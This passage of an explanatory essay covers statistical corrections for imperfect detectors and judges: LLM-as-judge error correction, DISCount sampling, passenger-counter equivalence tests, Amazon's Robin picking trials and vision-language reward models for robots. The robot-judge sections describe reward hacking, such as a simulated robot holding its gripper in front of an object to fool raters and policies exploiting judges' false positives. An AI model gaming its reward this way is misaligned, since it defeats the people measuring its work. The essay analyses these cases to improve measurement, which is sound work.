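| 200 jellyfish (true f = 0.107) | 1,200 | 208 | 209 |

The correction works well when the mix of bottles and stones changes, because s and f stay the same. It does not help with the jellyfish, and it makes the count worse in low sun, because the formula still subtracts 20 false positives but allows for too few misses.

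Even under the right conditions, s and f are only estimates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, study this problem for language models. One model judges whether another's answers are correct, and people check a sample to find the judge's error rates. If p is the true share of targets, q the share that the detector counts, m the number of cases it examines, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of targets and non-targets that people have checked, then approximately:

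variance of the corrected share = [q(1 − q)/m + p²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Running the detector on more cases shrinks only the first term, so reducing the other two requires people to check more cases. If the drone's owners had checked 100 bottles and 100 other objects, those two terms alone would give the corrected count a standard error of about 15 bottles, nearly all of it from f. Checking 40 bottles and 160 other objects would reduce it to between 12 and 13. But to find 40 bottles, someone would have to look at about 400 randomly chosen objects, and Choi and colleagues leave this kind of screening out of their comparison.

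Even without that cost, automated judges rarely reduced the number of human labels needed in their experiments. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. In just six of these pairs, correcting the judge would take fewer human labels than ignoring it and checking a random sample of answers. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, correcting the judge would not save labels for any pair.

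A judge's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to how many human labels it saves. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would take four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 80.5% of the time without separating good answers from bad ones.

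### When the people checking also make mistakes

Suppose the beach inspectors overlook one bottle in ten, never mistake anything else for a bottle, and miss bottles independently of the camera. If they check all 1,000 objects, they label 90 as bottles and 910 as other things. The camera counts 81 of their 90 bottles, so s still appears to be 0.9. It also counts 27 of the other 910 objects, including 9 bottles that the inspectors overlooked, so f appears to be about 0.03. With these values, the formula gives a corrected count of 90, the inspectors' own total. More labels of the same quality would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

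Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this by applying the inversion a second time, using the inspectors' error rates. If the inspectors have a sensitivity of 0.9 and no false positives, an estimate of 90 becomes 90 / 0.9 = 100. To learn those rates, the owners would need a more reliable reference, such as repeated labels or a panel of experts, much as the standardised lice count showed what farm staff missed. If they don't know how often their inspectors err, they can't determine the true count from a single label per object without further assumptions.

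Recovering the camera's own s and f for use on another beach requires the stronger assumption that the camera and the inspectors err independently, so that a bottle the inspectors overlook is no harder than usual for the camera to detect. Half-buried bottles would probably break this assumption. If the camera and the inspectors missed exactly the same ten bottles, the camera would appear to find every bottle. Choi and colleagues derived these corrections but did not test them on real annotators with known error rates.

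### Sampling in proportion to the detector's count

The inverted formula needs T, the total number of things the detector could have counted. T is clear for a list of exam answers, but a satellite photograph is not divided into a fixed number of objects that might be damaged buildings. Another approach treats whole images as the units and uses sampling to estimate the total count.

Checking images at random works, but it wastes effort when most of them contain nothing to count. In *IS-COUNT*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem for satellite surveys, where images are also expensive. They estimated that high-resolution coverage of the United States would cost about $164 million. Their method selects places with a probability based on population density or night-time brightness, counts the objects there, and divides each count by the probability of selecting that place. It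 needed as few as 0.01% of the images to estimate the number of buildings, cars, brick kilns or swimming pools.

Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCOUNT*, consider the case where researchers already have the images and human time is the main expense. Their method, DISCount, first runs a detector on every image. People then check images drawn with a probability proportional to the detector's own count. If gᵢ is the detector's count for an image, hᵢ the count after a human check, G the detector's total over all images and n the number of draws, then:

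estimated total = G × (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ / gᵢ)

The method multiplies the detector's total by the average ratio of checked to detected count. The table shows four satellite images that contain 80 damaged buildings in total, but the detector counted 100.

| Image | Detector's count | Checked count | Chance of selection | Ratio | Estimate from this image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0.5 | 50 |
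| B | 30 | 24 | 30% | 0.8 | 80 |
| C | 15 | 18 | 15% | 1.2 | 120 |
| D | 5 | 13 | 5% | 2.6 | 260 |

A single image may give the wrong answer, but the average over many draws is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.15 × 120 + 0.05 × 260 = 80. The average is right for any detector, however poor, because an image's chance of selection is gᵢ/G and its estimate is G × hᵢ/gᵢ. Multiplying the two cancels gᵢ and G and leaves hᵢ, so the expected estimate is the sum of the checked counts. A better detector makes the ratios hᵢ/gᵢ more alike, so people have to check fewer images.

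The argument fails if the detector counts zero in an image that contains targets. If it reported zero for image D, nobody would check that image, and the estimates would average 67 instead of 80 however many draws were made. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every count, so that every image has some chance of selection. This removes the bias but can make an occasional estimate far too high. If the detector had reported zero for D and the researchers added 1 to each count, they would select D about once in 99 draws, and that draw would give an estimate of 1,287 buildings.

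### Bird roosts and the Palu tsunami

Swallows and other birds gather in large roosts at night, and weather radar can often show them leaving. The United States has kept more than 250 million scans from its radar network over about 30 years. The best roost detectors have an average precision of only about 50%. In earlier work on a dozen stations around the Great Lakes, people had spent 184 hours screening nearly 64,000 detections. Perez and colleagues used this screened data as the true count. For each station and year, they used a single day as the sampling unit.

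Their other test used 113 satellite images of the area in Indonesia that the 2018 Palu tsunami hit. The images contained 31,394 labelled buildings, and the detector came from the winning entry in a competition on assessing building damage.

Without human checks, the detectors' totals were off by roughly 136% for damaged buildings and 149% for birds. To reduce the error to 20%, DISCount needed about a third as many checked images or days as random sampling. IS-COUNT needed about 1.6 times as many as DISCount, even though it used the true number of buildings in each satellite image as a guide, a number a relief agency would seldom have.

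Perez and colleagues also report that DISCount reduces labelling effort by a factor of 9 for birds and 12 for buildings, compared with random sampling. These larger figures assume that people verify the detector's boxes instead of drawing their own. In a study of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, drawing a box took a median of 25.5 seconds and verifying one took 9 seconds.

That assumption conflicts with the estimator's proof, which requires the full count for each image. Verifying boxes removes false positives but doesn't find buildings the detector missed, so a team that only verified boxes would get too low an estimate whenever the detector had missed any. The bird data could hardly reveal this problem, because the reference count came from screening detections, and a roost the detector never flagged would probably be missing from both counts. It is therefore safer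 to plan on the threefold saving in images.

The confidence intervals were also too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true total 95% of the time, but in the bird study even the best version of the method reached only about 80%. Perez and colleagues call this coverage "slightly low", although the intervals missed the true total about four times as often as they should have.

The four-image example shows how this can happen. Ten draws have a 60% chance of missing image D. When they miss it, the estimate tends to be too low, and the ratios from the other images look reassuringly similar. The intervals are meant to show people when they can stop checking, so people will tend to stop too early if the intervals are too narrow.

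Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025) improve on several of these points in *Active Measurement*, a follow-up from the same university. They retrain the detector as new labels arrive, never select the same image twice, and calculate the intervals with new methods. They use exact counts for the labelled images and estimate only the rest. In a photograph of a flock of tree swallows, labelling 50 small tiles gave an estimate of 11,977 birds, plus or minus 1,076. The true number was 12,486.

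More elaborate sampling does not always help. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested a related method on eight datasets and found that adapting the sample as labels arrived sometimes gave less efficient estimates than simpler approaches did. Uniform random sampling is therefore still a sensible baseline for any new application.

### Testing passenger counters

In Germany, regional transport associations sell tickets that are valid with many operators and then divide the revenue, often using passenger counts. Sensors above the doors of buses and trains produce these counts from 3D images. *Validation of automatic passenger counting* (Siebert and Ellenberger, 2019) gives an example of two operators with revenues of about €1 billion each. If one operator's count is 1% too low, the other's is 1% too high, and the counts determine only a tenth of the money, €2 million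 is misallocated every year.

The main requirement for a passenger-counting sensor is that its systematic error, meaning the average error as a share of average boardings, not exceed 1%. Random errors matter less because they tend to cancel out over many journeys. To check the systematic error, people count passengers at a sample of stops, often from video, and compare their counts with the sensor's. A widely used industry recommendation, VDV 457, sets out the procedure.

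Until 2018, VDV 457 mainly relied on a t-test, which assumes that the counter has no systematic error and fails it only if the sample gives strong evidence of one. Small or noisy samples rarely give such evidence, so they made a faulty counter more likely to pass. Siebert and Ellenberger found that a counter with a systematic error of exactly 1% had, in effect, an even chance of passing.

Very good counters could also fail the t-test. In one constructed example, three measurements covering at least 1,000 passengers were off by one, two and two people. The total error was at most 0.5%, but the errors were so consistent that the test rejected the counter. With a large enough sample, the test would reject almost any real device, since hardly any has an average error of exactly zero.

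An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the systematic error is 1% or more, and the counter passes only if the sample gives strong evidence that the error is smaller. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the error must lie between −1% and +1%:

|average error| + 1.96 × (standard deviation / √n) ≤ 1%

Here n is the number of door events, and each event covers the passengers who use one door at one stop. A larger sample narrows the interval, which makes a counter with an acceptably small error more likely to pass and one with an excessive error less likely to pass.

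*Data example*, a supplement to the paper, applies the test to a real counter from 2012. The sensor was exactly right in 94% of 1,907 door events, and its average error was −0.5%, with a confidence interval from −1.2% to 0.2%. The interval includes zero, so the data do not show that the counter is biased. But it also extends below −1%, so they don't show that the bias is acceptably small, and the counter fails the equivalence test. By Siebert and Ellenberger's formula, an unbiased counter with this much random variation would need about 4,600 door events to have a 95% chance of passing.

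VDV 457 adopted the equivalence test in July 2018, which made samples up to four times larger. Most of the cost is human labour. At least two people count each video, and a supervisor resolves any disagreement. Ellenberger and Siebert (2021), in *Introducing the Partitioned Equivalence Test*, therefore looked for a way to count fewer videos.

They first considered having an algorithm pick out the doubtful videos and checking only those. They gave this up because the algorithm would have had to catch every miscount. DISCount has the same weakness with images where the detector reports zero. In their final method, people count all the doubtful videos and a random sample of the apparently safe ones, and each sampled safe video gets extra weight to represent those that nobody checked. With the values they suggest, an operator would record about 9,300 door openings instead of 6,100, but people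 would count only about 2,400 of them. In simulations with real counts, the method cut costs by about half when an algorithm sorted the videos, and by 15% to 25% when people did all the work.

Some rules still use the older logic. Baden-Württemberg's *Anforderungskatalog „Automatische Fahrgastzählung“* (2026), the state's binding requirements for passenger counters, limits the overall deviation in the sample to 2% for most vehicles. A counter passes a separate test for systematic error when the confidence interval includes zero, which is easier with noisy data. Operators may instead use the procedures in a newer version of VDV 457, and those with a good counter and a large sample would have reason to do so.

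### Keeping the labels current

The inverted formula, DISCount and the equivalence test all need a labelled sample collected under the current conditions and policy. For the bird data, Perez and colleagues also tried a simpler correction that didn't use such a sample. For each radar station, they used 15 days from a single year to estimate how detected counts relate to true ones, then applied that relationship to other years. DISCount did better with fewer than 10 checked days per station, because those days came from the season it was counting.

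A passenger counter's certificate, by contrast, has to cover future journeys. Baden-Württemberg ties each certificate to a combination of sensor, door type, central unit and firmware. Comparison counts can support a new certificate for only three years, and operators must recheck a counter after any change to the vehicle that might affect it. Drivers' actions must also have no influence on the count. These rules are less suited to gradual changes in how people travel. If an operator began running fewer and fuller buses, crowding at the doors could increase the sensor's errors while the certificate remained valid.

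When a policy is trained on the count, labelling a new sample can correct the total without removing the incentive to distort it. On the beach, new labels from the flight over the jellyfish would give the correct f of 0.107, and the formula would again return 100 bottles. But if the owners then rewarded the route planner for the corrected count, each additional jellyfish would still add (0.5 − 0.107) / (0.9 − 0.107), or about half a bottle, to that count until someone labelled another sample.

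## Missed picks in Amazon's package-sorting robots

Amazon's engineers use machine learning to train a policy that chooses how the company's Robin robots act, aiming to reduce the number of missed picks. This differs from the counts of birds, damaged buildings and bus passengers, which nobody trained a policy to change.

Robin is a robotic arm that takes packages one at a time from a jumbled pile on a conveyor belt, scans them, and places each on a small mobile robot, which carries it towards the right loading dock. Amazon has more than 1,000 of these arms. Together they handle up to 6 million packages a day, according to Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*. Each arm holds packages with eight suction cups that it can switch on individually. Choosing how many to use is difficult because the arm might lift more than one package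 with too many, or drop its load with too few, according to Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it*.

Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, count three kinds of failure:

- A missed pick occurs when the robot tries to move a package and fails to place it on the mobile robot.
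- An infeasible pick occurs when the software finds no usable way to pick anything, because every option would cause a collision or demand a movement the arm cannot make.
- A multi-pick occurs when the robot lifts two or more packages at once.

A perception system built into the workcell detects missed picks, whereas other robotics teams might use a vision-language model as judge. If a missed package stays on the belt or falls back onto it, the robot can try again, though this takes extra time. If the package lands elsewhere, which Amazon calls an "amnesty" case, a person has to fetch it, and it may be damaged or block the machine. Placing two packages on one mobile robot is not a missed pick by this definition, so the count would probably treat it as a success.

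### Predicting which picks will succeed

Robin's software generates a list of candidate picks for each pile, each with a position, an angle and a set of active suction cups. Checking them all for collisions would take too long, so the software ranks them and executes the first that passes. Originally it ranked them by rules of thumb, such as taking the highest package first. Li, Keipour and colleagues replaced these rules with a model that predicts each candidate's chance of success (*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, 2023). Its inputs include the height of the package, the flatness of its surface, the number of active cups and how well they line up with the surface.

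The main training set contained about 395,000 past picks from hundreds of workcells. Failures are rare, so the team oversampled them to 15% of the training set, compared with about 6% of the picks used for testing. This gives the model more failures to learn from but inflates its estimates of the chance of failure. The odds roughly triple, so without a correction, a pick with a 5.6% chance of failing would appear to have a chance of about 15%. If the team drew the extra failures at random, the candidates would still be in the same order, which is enough for ranking them.

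For the same reason, the team judged the model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A model that always predicts success would be right more than 94% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

| Training data | AUC on picks near the centre | AUC on picks anywhere on the package |
|---|---|---|
| About 230,000 older picks near the centre | 0.725 | 0.807 |
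| About 395,000 recent picks near the centre | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| As above, with about a tenth replaced by random picks | 0.758 | 0.848 |

Amazon had programmed its robots to aim close to the centre of each package, so their records contained little information about picks elsewhere. But robots sometimes need to pick off-centre to avoid a neighbouring package or the wall of the conveyor. Replacing about a tenth of the training examples with picks from random positions considerably improved predictions for off-centre picks without worsening those near the centre. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with loose items. Adding about 8,500 randomly chosen picks, many of partly hidden items, raised the model's AUC on such picks from 0.859 to 0.881.

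The evidence for retraining on recent data is weaker. Li and colleagues credit it with the rise from 0.725 to 0.755 on picks near the centre, but the recent dataset was also 70% larger, so size may explain some of the gain. On picks from anywhere on the package, the model trained on older data did about equally well.

The team at first compared results before and after each change to find out whether better predictions led to fewer failures. *Pick Planning Strategies* explains that such comparisons are prone to bias and cannot reliably separate methods that differ only slightly. A change in the mix of packages, for example, could look like the effect of new software. The team therefore ran an A/B test of six versions during the same period, and each version made about 1.16 million picks across the fleet. With picks near the centre, the failure rate was 7.7% when the software ranked packages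 by rules of thumb and 6.3% when it ranked them by predicted success.

In the same test, allowing random picks anywhere on the package raised the failure rate from 7.7% to 9.4% with the rules of thumb, or about 20,000 extra failures. With the learned ranking, the rate rose only from 6.3% to 6.9%, because the model could filter out the worst of the random candidates. Gathering data with the learned ranking causes fewer extra failures, but the data are less random because the model's ranking again determines which picks the robots try.

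Li and colleagues named multi-picks as a type of failure in 2023 but did not report how many occurred, so their results do not show whether the better ranking changed how often Robin lifted two packages at once.

### From ranking picks to adjusting them

A ranker can only choose among the candidates it receives. The 2025 system also moves them. If F(s, a) is the predicted chance that pick a succeeds in scene s, the system looks for the pick a* with the highest prediction in a small neighbourhood N(a) around the original:

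a* = argmax F(s, a′), over a′ in N(a)

Searching the whole neighbourhood for every pick would be slow. Li and colleagues instead trained models to predict a good adjustment directly:

1. They took 1,000 picks that robots had made in test workcells and created about 28 variants of each by adding random changes to its position and rotation.
2. They used F to score the original and each variant.
3. For each pair, they recorded the move that leads from the lower-scoring pick to the higher-scoring one.
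4. They trained three models to predict this move, one for each horizontal direction and one for rotation.

The system can repeat the adjustment, and in the published examples the predicted success rises over two or three rounds. In one example, the original pick used two suction cups and the adjusted pick used three.

The robots never carried out the variants, so the adjustment models learned only from F which moves are improvements, and this makes errors in F more important. Random errors mainly make the forecast for the chosen pick too optimistic, as with the drone owner who picks the best of fifty equally good routes.

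Systematic errors can do more damage. If F overrated picks near the loose end of a bag, perhaps because robots had rarely tried them, the system would keep moving picks there. Ranking carries less of this risk when the candidates lie near the centre of the package, where F has the most data. Limiting the search to a small neighbourhood also reduces the risk somewhat. Averaging several models, as the 2023 system did with five, can help too, but only with errors that the models do not share.

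Other robotics researchers have met the same problem. *GraspGen* (2025) notes that a model trained only on successful grasps tends to propose some that fail. It simulates the grasps the model proposes and trains an evaluator on the results, so that the evaluator learns from the kinds of mistakes it will have to catch. *EquiGQNet* (2026) refined grasps against several evaluators, including GraspGen's. Performance fell more between simulation and real robots with GraspGen's evaluator than with the others, particularly on objects chosen to be difficult. The equivalent remedy for Robin would be to retrain F on the outcomes of adjusted picks, and Li and colleagues plan to use such data to build better predictors.

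Amazon trained F on missed picks, and retraining it this way would not change what it predicts. Even perfect predictions would give no reason to avoid a position that holds the package firmly and also catches the one beside it.

### The test of two million picks

The 2025 A/B test ran in test workcells that resemble Amazon's operations, and each group made one million picks. The control group used standard candidates with a learned ranker, and the treatment group used adjusted picks. The table gives 95% confidence intervals recomputed from the counts and rates, assuming picks are independent.

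| Failure | Control | Treatment | Change per million picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pick | 2.23% (2.20–2.26%) | 1.80% (1.78–1.83%) | about 4,300 fewer |
| Infeasible pick | 4.49% (4.45–4.53%) | 4.48% (4.44–4.52%) | about 100 fewer |
| Multi-pick | 0.84% (0.82–0.86%) | 0.89% (0.87–0.91%) | about 500 more |

Missed picks fell from 22,310 to 18,015, a reduction of 19%. Multi-picks rose by about 6%, from roughly 8,400 to 8,900.

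The published intervals are too narrow. For missed picks in the control group, Li and colleagues report an interval from 2.23% to 2.23%, which would require more than 30 million independent picks. The recomputed intervals are wider but still do not overlap for missed picks or multi-picks, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either change.

Picks are not fully independent, because one awkward pile or worn suction cup can cause several failures in a row. The difference in missed picks would remain statistically significant even if such clustering made the variance 100 times larger, but the multi-pick result would lose significance if the variance were about four times larger. The difference of 500 is uncertain, with an interval from about 240 to 760 before allowing for the rounding of the published rates.

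The rate of infeasible picks barely changed, so the robots did not reduce their missed picks by attempting less. If they had given up on more of the difficult piles, failures would have moved from the missed category to the infeasible one.

Errors in the perception system are also unlikely to have produced the improvement. By the formula from the beach example, the measured difference between the groups is (s − f) times the true difference. If s and f are the same in both groups, an imperfect detector makes the improvement look smaller than it is. The detector could exaggerate the improvement only if adjusted picks changed how often it erred, for instance by leaving packages in positions where it more easily overlooked a failure. Checking a sample from each group by hand would show whether this happened.

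### Why multi-picks rose

Li and colleagues hypothesize that better picks make the robot better at lifting things in general, which can include a neighbouring package. The hypothesis fits Amazon Science's warning about using too many suction cups and the example in which the adjusted pick used a third cup.

The increase in multi-picks is too large to come only from completing more picks. At the usual multi-pick rate of 0.84%, the 4,300 picks that no longer failed would have added only about 40. Either those picks came from unusually crowded piles, or the adjustments also turned some successful single picks into double ones.

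Another possible cause is that the vision system mistakes two packages for one. Amazon Science mentions that engineers found a Robin that had done this. If the system moves the cups towards the best part of what looks like a single large surface, it could place them across the boundary between the two packages. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a newer type of robot made the same mistake, sometimes failing to see the borders between transparent bags and moving several to the box together.

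Amazon could distinguish these explanations by sorting the multi-picks by the number of active cups and checking the images for merged packages. The increase should be greatest where the adjustment switched on more cups if a stronger hold is responsible, or where the software had outlined two packages as one if the vision system is responsible.

### Whether the trade is worthwhile

The adjustments prevented about 8.6 missed picks for every extra multi-pick, so they are a net gain unless a multi-pick does more than 8.6 times as much harm as a missed pick. Amazon has not published a comparison of the harm from each. Many missed picks need only another attempt, whereas two packages on one mobile robot can end up in the wrong place. Charles Swan, a software manager at Amazon Robotics, told Amazon Science that Robin loses some time if it finds and corrects a mistake, but that an uncorrected mistake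 could delay a product by a day or two. If Robin catches most of its multi-picks, the adjustments are clearly a net gain.

That depends on another detector, and multi-picks are hard to detect. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a baseline model on images from a different Amazon robot, which picks loose items. The model found only 34% of multi-picks and raised a false alarm on 5% of normal picks. According to the paper, warehouses typically need to find more than 95% of multi-picks, with false alarms below 1%. If Robin had a detector as poor as that baseline, a true multi-pick rate of 0.84% would appear as about 5.2%, nearly all of it false alarms.

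Robin's measured rate of 0.84% means that false alarms cannot affect much more than 0.84% of its normal picks, but it does not limit how many multi-picks the detector could fail to notice. If the detector found only half of them, the true increase in multi-picks would be about 1,000 per million picks, and the adjustments would prevent only 4.3 missed picks for each extra multi-pick. That would still be favourable if the two kinds of failure were about equally harmful.

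At 6 million packages a day, the rates from the test would mean about 26,000 fewer missed picks and 3,000 more multi-picks each day. An engineer who looked only at missed picks would have seen no downside. The team could see the increase because it also counted multi-picks, which the adjustment models were not optimized to reduce.

Amazon could add multi-picks to the objective, for example by training another predictor and subtracting a penalty for picks likely to lift two packages. Li and colleagues note that their method can accommodate other objectives. This would probably reduce multi-picks, but the robots would then also favor picks that the multi-pick detector doesn't flag, so the multi-picks it misses would matter more. Amazon would need a further check, such as having people review a sample of picks on video.

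A second count can also hide problems if it is only an average over the whole fleet, because Robin workcells differ in their arms, tools and surroundings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that an improvement in a fleet's average can conceal a decline on one version of a gripper. It adds that a robot can succeed more often and still perform worse overall if its recoveries take more time or human help. The count of missed picks in the 2025 test could hide an increase in human help, because it combines packages that stayed on the belt with those that a person had to retrieve.

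Wang and colleagues did separate these outcomes when they tested their model for loose items. From about 17,000 attempts over one week, they estimated that it could reduce "mispicks" by 38%, amnesty cases by 41% and multi-picks by 2% compared with Amazon's existing method. The fall in amnesty cases is particularly useful to know because those cases require human help. The model only evaluated candidate picks from an existing generator and did not adjust them, so the test provides little evidence about whether adjusting picks causes multi-picks.

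The test was also too small to detect a side effect like the one in the package trial. Wang and colleagues give percentages without the underlying counts, but if about 1% of the attempts were multi-picks, there would have been around 170. A comparison with an equally large control group would then have a margin of error of about 20%, too wide to distinguish a 2% reduction from a 6% increase. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.84% to 0.89% would require about 540,000 picks in each group.

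## Vision-language models that judge whether a robot succeeded

Amazon's sorting robots repeat one task, so engineers could build a perception system into each workcell to detect missed picks. A robot that opens drawers, stacks bowls and wipes tables needs either a separate detector for each task or one that can judge them all. The need is greatest in reinforcement learning, where every attempt must receive a number called a reward, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. People can score the attempts, but this takes a lot of labour, and hand-written rules for recognising success tend to be fragile.

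A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can judge whether a robot succeeded. It receives a video of the attempt and an instruction such as "open the drawer". Its output may be a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, or an estimate of progress at each moment. The training software turns this output into the reward, so the policy is trained on a counted objective with the model as the detector.

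The main experiments on such judges used simulators, video games, a few robot arms in laboratories, or recorded videos of real robots, and none involved a deployed fleet.

### The gripper in front of the camera

The best-known failure of this kind involved human judges. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. They trained a model to predict the choices and trained the policy on the model's predictions. Collecting 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of labour, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage.

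OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. If people preferred clips in which the gripper covered the object, the reward model would predict high rewards for that position, and the policy would learn to return to it without needing any understanding of its judges.

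OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue to counter a trick that a trained policy had found, but this dealt with only that trick.

### Why false positives do more harm

Suppose a judge approves a share s of successful attempts and a share f of failed ones, and the policy succeeds with probability p. Then:

expected reward = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p

If s and f are the same for every kind of attempt and s is larger than f, the reward still rises with p, so these mistakes slow learning without misdirecting it. Learning can be misdirected when some failures are much more likely than others to be approved, as happened with the jellyfish that the beach camera mistook for bottles.

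Early in training, a robot might succeed in 5% of its attempts to grasp a cup. If the judge recognises 70% of successes and never approves a failed grasp, these attempts earn an average reward of 0.035. Suppose the robot can also reliably block the camera's view, and the judge approves 10% of the attempts in which it does. Blocking the view earns an average of 0.10, so the policy learns to do it more often. The robot then practises grasping less, which makes it less likely to reach the 80% success rate at which grasping would earn 0.56.

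Removing the false positives would help, because blocking the view would then earn no reward. The policy would learn to grasp, though slowly, from its few recognised successes. Removing the false negatives instead would not help, because grasping would still earn only 0.05.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version of this argument. It treats the judge's rewards as estimates of how valuable each situation is, and derives a limit on the error they introduce into learning. The limit has two parts: how far the estimates fall short in situations that the best policy would visit, and how far they are too high in situations that the current policy visits. The second part cannot add to the error if the judge never overestimates. Otherwise, the policy may seek out overrated situations, which increases the second part and leads the policy further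 from the best one. The theorem does not imply that false negatives are harmless, since a judge that never gives any reward also never overestimates.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea in three game-like environments, without robots. Their judges were an older type of model that turns the footage and the instruction into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. These models still gave high scores when the researchers reversed the footage, negated the instruction or cut out part of the task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, the policy even received rewards when its character fell off cliffs.

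The researchers then wrote simulated judges that could read the game's internal state, to separate the effect of false positives from the models' other flaws. The table shows averages over five runs. All four versions also received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

| Judge | Runs that reached the goal | Learning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.55 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.61 |
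| Gives small rewards for coming close to a subgoal | 73.3% | 0.18 |
| Ignores the order of the instructions | 16.7% | 0.05 |

Huang and colleagues classify the judge in the first row as one that makes only false negatives. The policy trained with it did much better than those trained with either judge that makes false positives. With the last judge, the policy kept following the final instruction, to walk left to the door, and never fetched the key it needed.

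The exploration bonus matters to this result. Without a bonus or a judge, the policy never reached the goal, but with a perfect judge and no bonus, it always did. False negatives therefore do little harm only if something else leads the policy to success often enough. In robotics, human demonstrations can do this.

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, BiMI, makes the judge stricter. It pays a reward for an instruction only once, and only if the similarity score passes a threshold that about 90% of known successes would pass. It also pays less for instructions that the judge detects suspiciously often:

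reward = max(B − p, 0)

B is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is that instruction's share of all detections in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" makes up 40% of the detections, completing it earns 0.6.

The researchers trained new policies against this reward, so the test covered any attempts by the policies to exploit it. With one judge, Pixl2R, the score in a grid world rose from 12.4 to 37.5, and the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose slightly, from 0.142 to 0.162. The score fell from 9.4 to 8.0 in the survival game *Crafter*, where players have to repeat tasks such as drinking water and BiMI gives less reward for frequent ones.

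The improved judge compares less favourably with using no judge at all. When the policy also had a strong exploration bonus, adding the improved judge raised the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 0.174 to 0.267. In the grid world it made little difference (from 55.5 to 57.7), and in *Crafter* it lowered the score from 19.7 to 11.0.

On test recordings, 98% of the *Crafter* judge's detections were correct. But policies trained on its one-time rewards, without the deduction for frequency, scored 10.7, whereas policies with neither a judge nor a bonus scored 16.8. The test recordings came from expert players, and a policy that is still learning gets into many situations that experts avoid.

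### Judges that have rarely seen failure

The training data for newer robot judges has a similar gap. Robotics researchers usually collect demonstrations of tasks done well, because they want policies to imitate them. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) took demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million, and gave each one they took the top score of 5. A judge trained only on such videos could do well by always answering 5.

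Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this lack of failures makes judges too generous. They tested three judges on videos from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score the results. For pairs of attempts at the same task, they checked how often each judge preferred the attempt that people had scored higher. Guessing would agree with people half the time. The judges agreed with them in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools.

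These percentages show that the judges often disagreed with people, but they don't establish that the judges were too generous, because a judge that was too harsh could rank attempts just as badly. The evidence for generosity comes from individual videos. In one, a robot spilled some of the nuts it was pouring outside the plate, and two of the judges kept raising its reward. In another, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl that the instruction had told it to avoid, and all three judges gave high rewards. Tian and colleagues point out that people can spot these failures from the same videos, though better sensors might still help.

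Lee and colleagues made up for the missing failures by altering successful demonstrations. They paired videos with different instructions, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short without changing the instruction, so that the robot appears to stop before it has finished. Adding RoboArena's real failures brought the total to about 45,000 training examples, which they used to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

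The RoboReward paper tested 22 models on 2,831 other examples that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.81 points, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, by 0.91.

The altered videos explain much of the improvement. Without them, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But on the RoboArena videos alone, which contain real failures, the error was about 0.80 with or without the altered videos. Lee and colleagues conclude that the altered videos add variety that RoboArena lacks, since it uses a single type of robot. That is plausible, but most of the other failures in the test came from the same process of relabelling and cutting, so the result does not establish that a judge trained on altered successes will recognise real failures by an unfamiliar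 robot.

The researchers also ran a stronger test by training policies on a real robot arm. They started with a policy that already imitated demonstrations and improved it with rewards from a person, RoboReward or Gemini. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
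| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, chance could explain the gaps between RoboReward and the person, but it is less likely to explain RoboReward's lead over Gemini. RoboReward's scores therefore remained useful when policies trained on them, although only on two short tasks. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the robot training without the altered videos, so the videos' contribution to this result is unknown.

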